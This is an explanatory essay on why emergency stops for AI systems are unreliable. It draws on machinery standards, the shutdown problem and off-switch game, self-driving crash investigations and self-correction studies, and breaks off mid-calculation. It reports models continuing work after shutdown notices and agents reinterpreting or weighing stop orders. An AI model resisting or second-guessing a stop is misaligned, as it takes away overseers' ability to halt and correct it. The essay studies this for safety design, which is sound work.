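# Why an emergency stop for an advanced AI system is hard to make reliable when the system itself judges what counts as an emergency

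## What an emergency stop is and where the machine's judgement enters

An emergency stop is a function that halts a system quickly to prevent or limit harm, with priority over the system's other functions. Machine tools, escalators and trains have emergency stops. In the simplest case, a person sees trouble and presses a button, and the machine has no part in the decision. Designers can, however, give an advanced AI system a part in that decision. The system may have to recognise that something has gone badly wrong, or accept that an order to stop applies to what it is doing. Either way, the stop depends on the system's judgement, and faulty judgement may be why the system needs to be stopped.

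### The red button

On a factory machine, the emergency stop is usually a red, mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The button has to be easy to see and reach because a split-second reaction may be crucial, according to the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), a guidance paper on EU machinery law.

Pressing the button forces electrical contacts apart. *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the international standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires the button's movement to separate the contacts directly, through rigid parts and not through a spring, so a broken spring cannot keep the circuit closed. Switches or valves further down the line then cut the energy supply to the motors or cylinders that move the machine. The button latches, and the stop command lasts until someone releases the button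 by hand. Releasing it does not restart the machine. Some machines have a rope along their length instead of a button, and these must stop if the rope breaks.

The current edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override all other functions in every operating mode. The stop has this priority because an emergency, as ISO defines it, can arise in normal operation or from the failure of any part of the machine. If an ordinary function could override the stop, a failure in that function could block it. However, the stop must not interfere with releasing trapped people or with fire suppression, and it must not create new hazards. For example, a magnetic clamp that holds a workpiece may have to keep its power.

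The requirement that an emergency stop always be available is strict. Some small drilling machines have a hinged yellow flap with a red knob that covers the ordinary start and stop buttons, and hitting the knob presses the stop button underneath. The European Commission does not accept the flap as an emergency stop because a worker can leave it open.

What happens after the signal differs from machine to machine. Engineers sort stops into three categories, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, distinguishes by what happens to the power:

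- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts at once. This is an uncontrolled stop.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, and cuts it once the machine has stopped.
- A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

Control Design, a trade publication, recommends cutting the power at once in a fire, but doing so can cause harm in other situations. A cold mill holds sheet metal under high tension, and a sudden loss of power leaves the tension on the sheet, which may then break. A category 1 stop reduces the tension before cutting the power. In its 1996 edition, ISO allowed only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, probably because a category 2 stop leaves the machine powered, with only its control system keeping it from moving. A category 1 stop also relies on the control system, but only until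 the machine is at rest. An orderly stop is therefore less independent of the controller, which may be what has failed.

### Five steps

Any emergency stop breaks down into five steps:

1. Notice the fault.
2. Judge it an emergency.
3. Send the signal.
4. Act on the signal.
5. Reach a safe state.

A system can notice and judge without having a mind. It notices a fault if something inside it changes when the fault occurs, and it judges if some process turns that change into a decision to stop or carry on.

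On the factory machine, a person does the first three steps, the third with one hand movement, and a circuit does the fourth. ISO's 1996 diagram of the emergency stop function starts when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary, so everything that leads to that awareness happens outside the device.

The 2015 edition also obliges designers to ensure that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". Designers consider those effects beforehand, in a risk assessment that settles details such as the category of the stop, the rate of braking and any shutdown sequence. The person at the button needs only to believe that there is danger, and the circuit then operates without any further evaluation. An AI agent that chooses its actions by their expected results works in the opposite way, because it makes every decision by considering the resultant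 effects.

| Step | Factory button | Self-stop by an AI agent | Stop order to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | A person | The agent | A person or an outside device |
| Judge it an emergency | A person | The agent | A person or an outside device, and possibly the agent again |
| Send the signal | A person, through the button | The agent | A person or an outside device |
| Act on the signal | A circuit | The agent | The agent, unless the order bypasses it |
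| Reach a safe state | Motors and brakes | The agent and the systems it works on | The agent and the systems it works on |

### Self-stop and stop order

A self-stop is a stop that the machine starts because it has judged that something is wrong. Factories use a limited form of it. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the company's robots can start all three categories of stop themselves. Light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners interrupt a machine's movement when someone comes too close. The European Commission classes these as protective devices rather than emergency stops, and manufacturers must supply them in addition to the emergency stop button. ISO's definition of an emergency stop likewise requires "a single human action". That definition is too narrow for AI systems, because some faults may develop faster than any person can follow, or where nobody is looking.

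A light curtain involves little judgement because it only detects whether something has interrupted its beam. According to the European Commission's guide for manufacturers, EU machinery law also requires that if any component of a protective device fails, the moving parts stop or cannot start. Some automatic stops do not rely on the robot's program at all. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace-safety agency, defines a "limiting device" as one that stops all robot motion independently of the control program.

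Suppose instead that a company uses an AI agent, a language model that issues commands to other programs, to clear duplicate entries out of its customer database overnight. The agent treats any two customers with the same surname and address as one person, so it begins to delete the records of family members who live together. To stop itself, the agent would have to notice that the number of records was falling and classify this as damage. But the deletions are correct under the agent's own rule, and a clean-up is supposed to reduce the number of records.

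A stop order is an instruction to stop that comes from a person or an outside device. In the morning an engineer at the same company reads the complaints and messages the agent to stop the clean-up. This is an improvement, because someone outside the agent has noticed the problem and judged it. But whereas an emergency stop button opens a circuit, the message reaches the model as text alongside the original task, and the agent's next command depends on how the model interprets the two together. The model may conclude that the sender lacks the authority to give the order, that the order does not cover a job already in the queue, or that finishing the current batch is safer than leaving the data inconsistent. In effect the agent judges the situation again, and its verdict replaces the engineer's. If the engineer instead withdrew the agent's access to the database, the agent could not change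 the records, whatever it concluded about the order.

This kind of safeguard can fail in two ways. It is underactive if it misses an emergency and the system doesn't stop when it should, and overactive if it raises a false alarm and the system stops unnecessarily. The deletions above are a missed emergency. It would have been a false alarm if the agent had frozen halfway through removing records that really were duplicates.

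How much harm a false alarm does depends on the fifth step. A safe state is one in which the system can stay halted without causing harm. A drill without power is usually close to a safe state. A half-merged customer database may not be, if the billing program is due to send invoices from it at noon. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raise the same difficulty in *Corrigibility* for an AI system that has begun to put up a building. If the system gives up control of its heavy machinery the instant the signal arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. This resembles the choice between categories 0 and 1, but factory engineers can make that choice in advance for a known machine. Nobody can list all the situations in which an agent with open-ended tasks might be told to stop, so the agent is likely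 to make part of the decision about how to stop.

### Two statements of the shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* also contains the original statement of the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it meets four requirements. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the damage, which requires some ability to notice faults. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

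The shutdown problem is their small test case for all this. It concerns an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks whichever action has the highest average score under some numerical function *U*. The task is to write a *U* that will "incentivize shutting down when the shutdown button is pressed" without unwanted side effects. They set five conditions:

1. *U* must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
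2. *U* must not give it an incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. *U* must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. *U* must give it an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent should maximise the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals, which may contain mistakes.

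Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five conditions. They grant that it is easy to build a simple machine that stops when someone presses a button. The problem begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking people out of using it.

In their model, the agent takes an action *a*₁, receives an observation *o* that shows whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a final action *a*₂ so as to maximise *U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂). In terms of the five steps, the programmers notice and judge, the signal always arrives intact, and the only difficulty is how the agent acts before and after it arrives. The model also assumes that a specification of safe shutdown is available, which Soares and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. It does not include a self-stop, though they say that they would ideally want a system that understands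 that it may be flawed, and that in 2015 nobody was close to a formal account of such a system.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the problem more loosely and replaces the button with a request. His agent must shut down "in circumstances C when requested to do so", must not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He drops the third of the five conditions because he sees nothing clearly wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe. He adds C because the desirable response to a request may depend on the situation. For most of his argument, C covers only situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

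The restatement does not specify who decides whether C holds. Thorstad is examining arguments that AI threatens human survival, and for that purpose a theorist can apply the label C from outside. An agent that obeyed every request would satisfy his first condition whatever C was, without having to judge whether C held. The difficulty arises when designers want the agent to keep running outside C, perhaps because needless stops are expensive or because strangers can send it messages. The agent then has to sort requests into those that fall under C and those that do not, and the stop order is only as reliable as that sorting. With Thorstad's own C, the agent would have to predict the consequences of its own future actions, which is far harder than detecting whether something has interrupted a beam of light. Laws and company policies also define emergencies, but someone or something still has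 to apply those definitions to each case.

Thorstad's partial answer is that the request is itself evidence. When a person asks for a stop, especially urgently, the agent gains a reason to think that carrying on would end badly. The off-switch game, a model of a machine that chooses between acting, switching itself off and letting a person decide, builds on the same idea. How well this works still depends on the agent's judgement, because the agent decides whether the request is good evidence.

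### Failing to recognise and refusing to stop

Soares and colleagues are mainly worried about resistance. They argue that, for almost any *U*, an agent can score higher if it keeps operating, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. An agent that resists in this sense has detected a stop or anticipates one, and acts against it to protect a goal. An agent can fail to recognise an emergency without any such incentive. The database agent is wrong about what a duplicate is. It has nothing to gain from survival and no plan to evade anyone, and it might well stop at once if something exposed the error.

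The two can look alike from outside, because in both cases an order goes out and the deletions continue. This ambiguity matters in an experiment that Thorstad discusses. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of cases, which looks like resistance. Researchers at Google DeepMind then strengthened the shutdown instruction and explained that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem. The apparent resistance disappeared in the three leading models they tested. It also disappeared when they told the models that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that was protecting itself would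 presumably have had more reason to resist after hearing that.

The follow-up does not prove that confusion explained the original behaviour. A clearer order can correct a model's reading of the situation or change which instruction it prioritises, and the visible result is the same. The cause affects how to repair the system. Clearer orders and better monitoring should help if the agent has misread its situation, but they may do little if it is resisting, and giving it more information about the planned stop could even make evasion easier.

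## Why a faulty machine may not recognise its own fault

The database agent, which mistakes relatives' records for duplicates, will probably miss its own error. If it pauses after a thousand deletions to check its work, it applies the same rule, and every deletion looks correct. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and the safeguard meant to catch its failure. A self-stop is especially vulnerable because the same machine does the work and judges whether the work has gone wrong.

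### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose a system develops a fault in 1 case out of 100, and its fault detector fails in 1 case out of 100. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or once in 10,000. But if the fault also disables the detector half the time, both fail together in about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of cases, or once in 200. Missed emergencies are then about fifty times as common, and testing the detector on a healthy system would not reveal the increase.

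In general, let *p* be the probability of a fault, *q* the probability that the detector fails for reasons of its own, and *c* the share of faults that also blind the detector. The probability of a missed emergency is then

*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*]

Once *c* is large, *q* hardly matters. With *p* at 0.01, the results are:

| Detector's own failure rate (*q*) | Missed emergencies if failures are unrelated | Missed emergencies if half of all faults blind the detector |
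|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 182 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 198 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |

Making the detector ten times more reliable barely reduces missed emergencies if half of all faults blind it. Even if only 1 fault in 100 blinds it, and *q* is 1 in 100, missed emergencies are about twice as common as they would be if the failures were unrelated.

Functional-safety engineers, who work out how reliable protective equipment has to be, use the beta factor (β) to describe the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backup. Suppose two identical pressure sensors each fail in 1 case out of 100, and β is 0.05. Shared causes disable both sensors in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of cases, and separate failures coincide in (0.95 × 0.01)², or about 0.00009. Both sensors therefore fail in about 1 in 1,700 cases, compared with 1 in 10,000 if there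 were no shared causes. In the simplest version of the model, a shared cause disables every sensor, so adding a third identical one improves the figure only to about 1 in 2,000.

Engineers lower β by making the backup different from the main system and keeping the two apart. They may buy it from another manufacturer, give it its own power supply, or have it measure something else. This is harder with software, because two copies of a program that receive the same input will usually make the same mistake, so β is close to one for design errors. A language model that reviews its own work is a less clear case, because it can respond differently to the same material when the prompt changes. To measure how much the model's work and its reviews tend to fail together, researchers cannot test the two separately. They have to introduce an error and see whether the review still catches it.

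### How a fault hides itself

The simplest reason a machine may not recognise its own fault is that its input is wrong. If the thermometer in a boiler sticks at 60 degrees, the controller keeps heating. An overheating alarm that reads the same thermometer stays silent, however well designed it is, because the reading is normal. Only a second source of evidence, such as a pressure gauge, can expose the fault.

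A machine can also miss its own fault when its categories do not fit what it detects. Software that sorts objects into categories has to label every object, and its later steps rely on those labels. A warehouse robot whose categories are "box", "shelf" and "person" might label a worker crouching under a tarpaulin as a box. Its planner would then correctly follow the rule for boxes. Designers can add a category for unknown objects, but this helps only if the software treats those objects with caution. The machine's goals can be wrong too. If a programmer puts a minus sign where a plus sign belongs, the machine may describe the situation accurately and still score the damage as success.

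Designers could make a system stop when it reports low confidence, for example when it cannot identify an object. This safeguard works only if confidence falls when the input is unfamiliar, and in many neural networks it may not. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of classifier becomes almost certain of its answer on inputs far enough from its training data.

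A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a simple component of many neural networks. It passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every category is a straight-line function of the input. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. Since the regions are finite in number and convex, the point α*x* eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, the score of category *k* is

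*f*ₖ(α*x*) = α(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ

where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed for that region. The gap between the leading category and any other therefore keeps growing as α grows. The network converts scores into confidence with the softmax function, which divides e to the power of one category's score by the sum of the same quantity over all categories. With two categories, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88 per cent. Five times further out the gap is about 10, and the confidence is 99.995 per cent.

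The network has no data from this part of the space, so it extends a straight line that fitted the data elsewhere, as if someone used a ten-year-old's growth rate to predict that a fifty-year-old would be nearly four metres tall. The result holds for almost every direction in which one can scale an input, provided that no two categories share the same *v* within a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine ordinary training producing a network that breaks this condition.

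A more serious limit is that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so a photograph cannot be scaled indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95 per cent on new pictures of the familiar kinds, 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers and 83 per cent on random noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar inputs, but not by enough to be a good alarm. A threshold low enough to accept 95 per cent of the familiar pictures would also have accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers. Networks trained on handwritten digits did much better, and the same kind of threshold accepted only 12 per cent of pictures of clothing.

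The researchers also scaled up random noise until the networks reached 99.9 per cent confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Even then, the ordinary networks gave answers with more than 95 per cent confidence in at least 98.7 per cent of trials. So a network can still give very confident answers for valid images that resemble nothing in its training data, at least if someone searches for such images.

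Training can partly fix this problem. When Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise, its average confidence on noise dropped to 10 per cent, the same as an even guess among ten categories. On house numbers it dropped to 26 per cent, and the error rate on familiar pictures did not rise. But on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other kinds of objects, confidence stayed at 76 per cent. The training worked less well on images that closely resembled the originals, which are the ones a safeguard most needs help with.

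A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra category to the classifier and proves that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence. In ReLU networks, the extra category dominates the original ones far from the training data. The unlimited overconfidence therefore comes from a particular design, and designers can remove it. However, the proof concerns inputs far from the training data, and a dangerous mistake can involve an input quite close to it. The two theorems also don't apply directly to language models, because their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and can't be multiplied by α.

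### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

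| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
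| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and the system tracked her until the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions when it predicted where she would go next, although those positions showed her walking steadily across the road. It treated a new "other" object as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane to travel along that lane, so neither prediction put her in front of the car.

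The constant relabelling was a sign that none of the labels fitted. A cautious driver who could not make out what was moving ahead would probably have slowed down. The design that the NTSB describes had no mechanism for braking in response to that uncertainty.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking more abrupt than a set limit. When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The system did not alert the operator during that second. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

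The car travelled about 19 metres in that second, slowing slightly because it was approaching a planned turn. When the second was over, the system still predicted a collision, and avoiding it still required harder braking than the limits allowed. Uber had designed the system to sound an alert and slow down gradually in that case, rather than brake as hard as it could merely to make an impact less severe. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

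The delay shows one drawback of designing around an unreliable detector. Uber knew that its system sometimes detected hazards that were not there, so it added a check. The check used the same perception software that had taken more than four seconds to find the hazard, and it used up most of the remaining time.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It had a form of self-stop and could disengage when it detected a fault such as a problem with data recording. But it could not detect that it had mislabelled a pedestrian as a "bicycle", because its self-diagnosis covered the machinery and not the software's interpretation of data from working sensors.

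Uber relied on the operator as the independent safeguard. The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She began looking down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including weak oversight of operators. It described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A human supervisor is therefore less independent of the machine than the formal role implies, because a long run of good performance can make the supervisor worse at noticing a failure.

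The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, so the system might well have avoided fewer collisions in reality. Still, it did not depend on Uber's classifications, which made it the kind of backup that lowers β. After the crash, Uber left Volvo's system switched on during autonomous driving, changed its own software to keep an object's history after a relabelling, and allowed that software to brake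 hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Five years later a driverless taxi did stop, and then started again. On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Nobody was inside the Cruise car. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two documents. Measured from the moment when the Cruise car touched the pedestrian, the main events were:

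- 2.9 seconds before: the other car, a Nissan in the adjacent lane, hit her at about 22 mph.
- 0.78 seconds before: she landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it.
- 0.25 seconds before: the Cruise car, at 19.1 mph, began to brake and steer.
- 0 seconds: it hit her at 18.6 mph, and its collision detection system recorded a side impact.
- 0.23 seconds after: its left front wheel ran over her.
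- 1.78 seconds after: it came to a stop.
- 1.83 seconds after: it began to move again, with her underneath.
- 5.8 seconds after: it entered a degraded mode because its wheels were not turning consistently.
- 8.8 seconds after: it stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car was programmed to respond differently to different collisions. It should have made an emergency stop after this one, staying where it was. Instead, the software misclassified the crash as a side collision and directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane and stop there. Pulling over is normally sensible, since a car that blocks traffic can cause another accident, but the misclassification made it dangerous here.

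Exponent traced the wrong diagnosis to an error in the software's track, its running estimate of where the pedestrian was. By the time of the impact, that estimate had drifted from her actual position. Koopman points out that the car's own body hid much of the area from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The wrong input led the software to classify the accident as a "side collision", a valid category that did not fit this case.

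A second wrong input, an error in the map, helped set the car moving. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, so it already met the requirement for pulling over. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the wrong diagnosis. Exponent found that the pedestrian's unstable classification did not contribute to this part of the accident, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian. Cruise had thus avoided one of the weaknesses that mattered in Tempe.

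The car had evidence that could have corrected the diagnosis. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. About two seconds into the second movement, the car's traction control reacted because her body was resisting the motion. According to the analysis that Cruise commissioned, an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

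A comparison of wheel speeds finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, the mismatch accumulated, and the car went into a degraded mode that brought it to a halt. This check did not involve pedestrians or types of collision, so the wrong diagnosis could not disable it. Without it, the car might have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet. But the check needed four seconds of movement to detect the mismatch, and the car then took another three seconds to stop.

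Remote operators could not help in time either. After its first stop, the car paused for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. The operators, in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, because a pedestrian it had recently tracked had probably been hit and had then disappeared from its tracking. The software could have followed that rule by detecting that it had lost track of her, even if it could not detect that she was underneath.

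Cruise recalled its software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise described the defect as a collision detection subsystem that could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. Exponent had found no hardware or software failure. Both statements can be true if "failure" means that a component did not do what its designers specified. Like Uber's car, Cruise's acted as designed but on a wrong description of the scene, and a self-test that compares components with their specifications cannot detect that error.

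These accidents show how a fault can defeat a self-check, but they cannot provide a value for *c*, because investigators write long reports about the cases in which the checks failed and not about those in which they worked. The San Francisco accident was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars.

### How well language models catch their own errors

In an experiment, unlike in an accident report, researchers can insert the error themselves and count how often the system catches it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) did this by giving language models a question and an answer that contained a mistake. The wrong answer appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it and was continuing from there. The question and the mistake were the same in both conditions, so any difference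 in how often the model caught the mistake came from who appeared to have written it.

The questions came in three sets. The first had 286 trivial questions with mistakes as plain as 1 + 1 = 3. The second had 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error planted in the reasoning, and the third had 448 questions with genuine errors from solutions that language models had written. A model succeeded only if it reached the correct final answer, so noticing the mistake without fixing it did not count.

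Tsui measures a model's "self-correction blind spot" by comparing how often it corrects errors that appear to be its own with how often it corrects the user's errors. The blind spot is 1 minus the ratio of the first rate to the second. If a model fixes 80 per cent of mistakes when they come from the user and 20 per cent when they appear in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. A value of zero means that the model corrects both equally often.

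Across 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, the average blind spot was 64.5 per cent. It was similar, at 62.8 per cent, on logic puzzles and object-tracking tasks. Two commercial models from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, did somewhat better, at 52.5 and 41.4 per cent. All these models could correct many of the mistakes but did not do so when the mistakes seemed to be their own. In terms of the five steps of an emergency stop, they had the knowledge they needed to judge, but nothing prompted them to use it.

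The cause seems to lie largely in the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however", which often introduce a correction. The median count was zero in ordinary training examples, but 30 and 170 in two collections of examples from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People who write example answers, or choose between them, prefer polished text without false starts, so ordinary training data contains few examples of someone making a mistake and then fixing it.

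Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, without any training. Fine-tuning one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76 per cent. In two smaller models, Tsui also directly shifted the internal activity away from the pattern that goes with the model's own turn and towards the one that goes with a user's message. The models then corrected more of the mistakes in their own replies. This shift and the word "Wait" worked almost independently, so there is probably more than one reason why a model fails to check itself.

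Reasoning models gave the best results. Their blind spots were small, and some were negative, meaning the model corrected slightly more mistakes in its own reply than in the user's message. The open model Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning. It recovered from 4.5 per cent of the planted mistakes in its own reply with reasoning off, 79 per cent with "Wait" added, and 89 per cent with reasoning on. Language models in general are therefore not inherently poor at catching their own errors. Most leading models released since then reason before they answer, so these results are probably a better guide to them than the 64.5 per cent.

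The same study had a less encouraging result for errors that models had made themselves. Planted mistakes are useful for an experiment, but a model may well know better than to make them. Tsui therefore also collected mathematical and factual errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as the user's. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. This is a lower bound on the share that the models had the knowledge to catch, because they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it even when the error came from outside.

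This ambiguity makes little difference to an emergency stop, since the error goes uncaught either way. If a model makes a mistake in 1 answer out of 100, and a second look by the same model misses about 90 per cent of those mistakes, about 1 answer in 110 still contains a mistake after review. If the review instead missed 1 mistake in 100, independently of the first failure, the figure would be 1 in 10,000. The comparison slightly understates the models' ability to correct themselves, because the sample leaves out mistakes they corrected while writing. It nevertheless suggests that prompting and training can remove the blind spot for errors a model has the knowledge to recognise, but that errors caused by gaps in its knowledge remain.

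It is unclear how far these results apply to an agent in the middle of a long task. Tsui's questions have known answers, and the models had to correct a piece of text. An agent may have to recognise a mistake it made hours earlier, without a known answer to check against, and then decide to halt instead of trying to repair the damage while it carries on.

Tsui suggests that systems of several agents may avoid part of the blind spot, because one agent's output reaches the next as outside input. That should help a good deal with planted errors. For a model's natural errors, a second agent built on the same model would probably share most of the gaps in knowledge, and β would stay high. A reviewer built on a different model might do better, to the extent that its training differed. For the customer database, a crude check by a separate program could do better still. The program might count how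 many of the deleted customers had placed an order in the past month, which doesn't require deciding what counts as a duplicate.

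## When a machine has reason to accept a stop order

A machine can miss its own faults, so someone else may have to order it to stop. But a machine that obeys every stop order can also be dangerous. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. If the car stopped whenever the toddler pressed a button, it might stop in fast traffic for no reason. A car with some judgement could ignore the toddler and still obey a police officer.

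The same judgement could also lead the car to ignore the officer. The strongest case for allowing that judgement anyway is that a machine has its own reason to accept a stop order if it takes into account that it may be wrong about what people want. The off-switch game is a mathematical version of this argument.

### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a person and a machine. The machine has a plan that would be worth some amount *U* to the person, and *U* is negative if the plan would do harm. The machine moves first and has three options:

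- It can carry out the plan without asking, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The machine's only goal is to get the best result for the person. But it does not know *U*, because she cannot write down everything she wants, so it has only a probability for each value *U* might take. The person knows *U*. If she is perfectly rational, she lets the plan go ahead when *U* is positive and switches the machine off when *U* is negative.

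To compare its options, the machine works out the average result of each, weighting every possible value of *U* by its probability. The letter E stands for this average. Acting without asking is worth E[*U*], and if that is negative, the machine would do better to switch itself off. The best it can do alone is therefore max(E[*U*], 0), the larger of the two. Deferring to the person is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because she turns every negative result into 0. The gain from deferring is

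E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This gain is never negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. If the machine gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, the gain is positive, and the machine has a reason to leave its off switch working.

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The gain of 6 over acting comes entirely from the bad plans that the person stops. If the two values were equally likely, acting would be worth −5, so a machine on its own would switch itself off, but deferring would still be worth 5. In this model, a machine that can defer to a reliable person therefore has no reason to switch itself off on its own initiative.

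The argument works only because the person's decision depends on *U*. If a random event such as lightning switched the machine off half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the machine would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as the difference between their model and the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues, where the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, a stop order is evidence that the plan is worse than the machine estimated.

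Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons why an AI system might still not defer. First, it might not value learning, since the theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and some other decision rules can favour refusing free information. Second, even a system that values learning might not be certain that the person's response will reveal what she actually prefers.

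### How often the person can be wrong

People make mistakes, so suppose that the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. She then allows a good plan with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. In the example above, deferring is worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 20 = 7 − 13*e*

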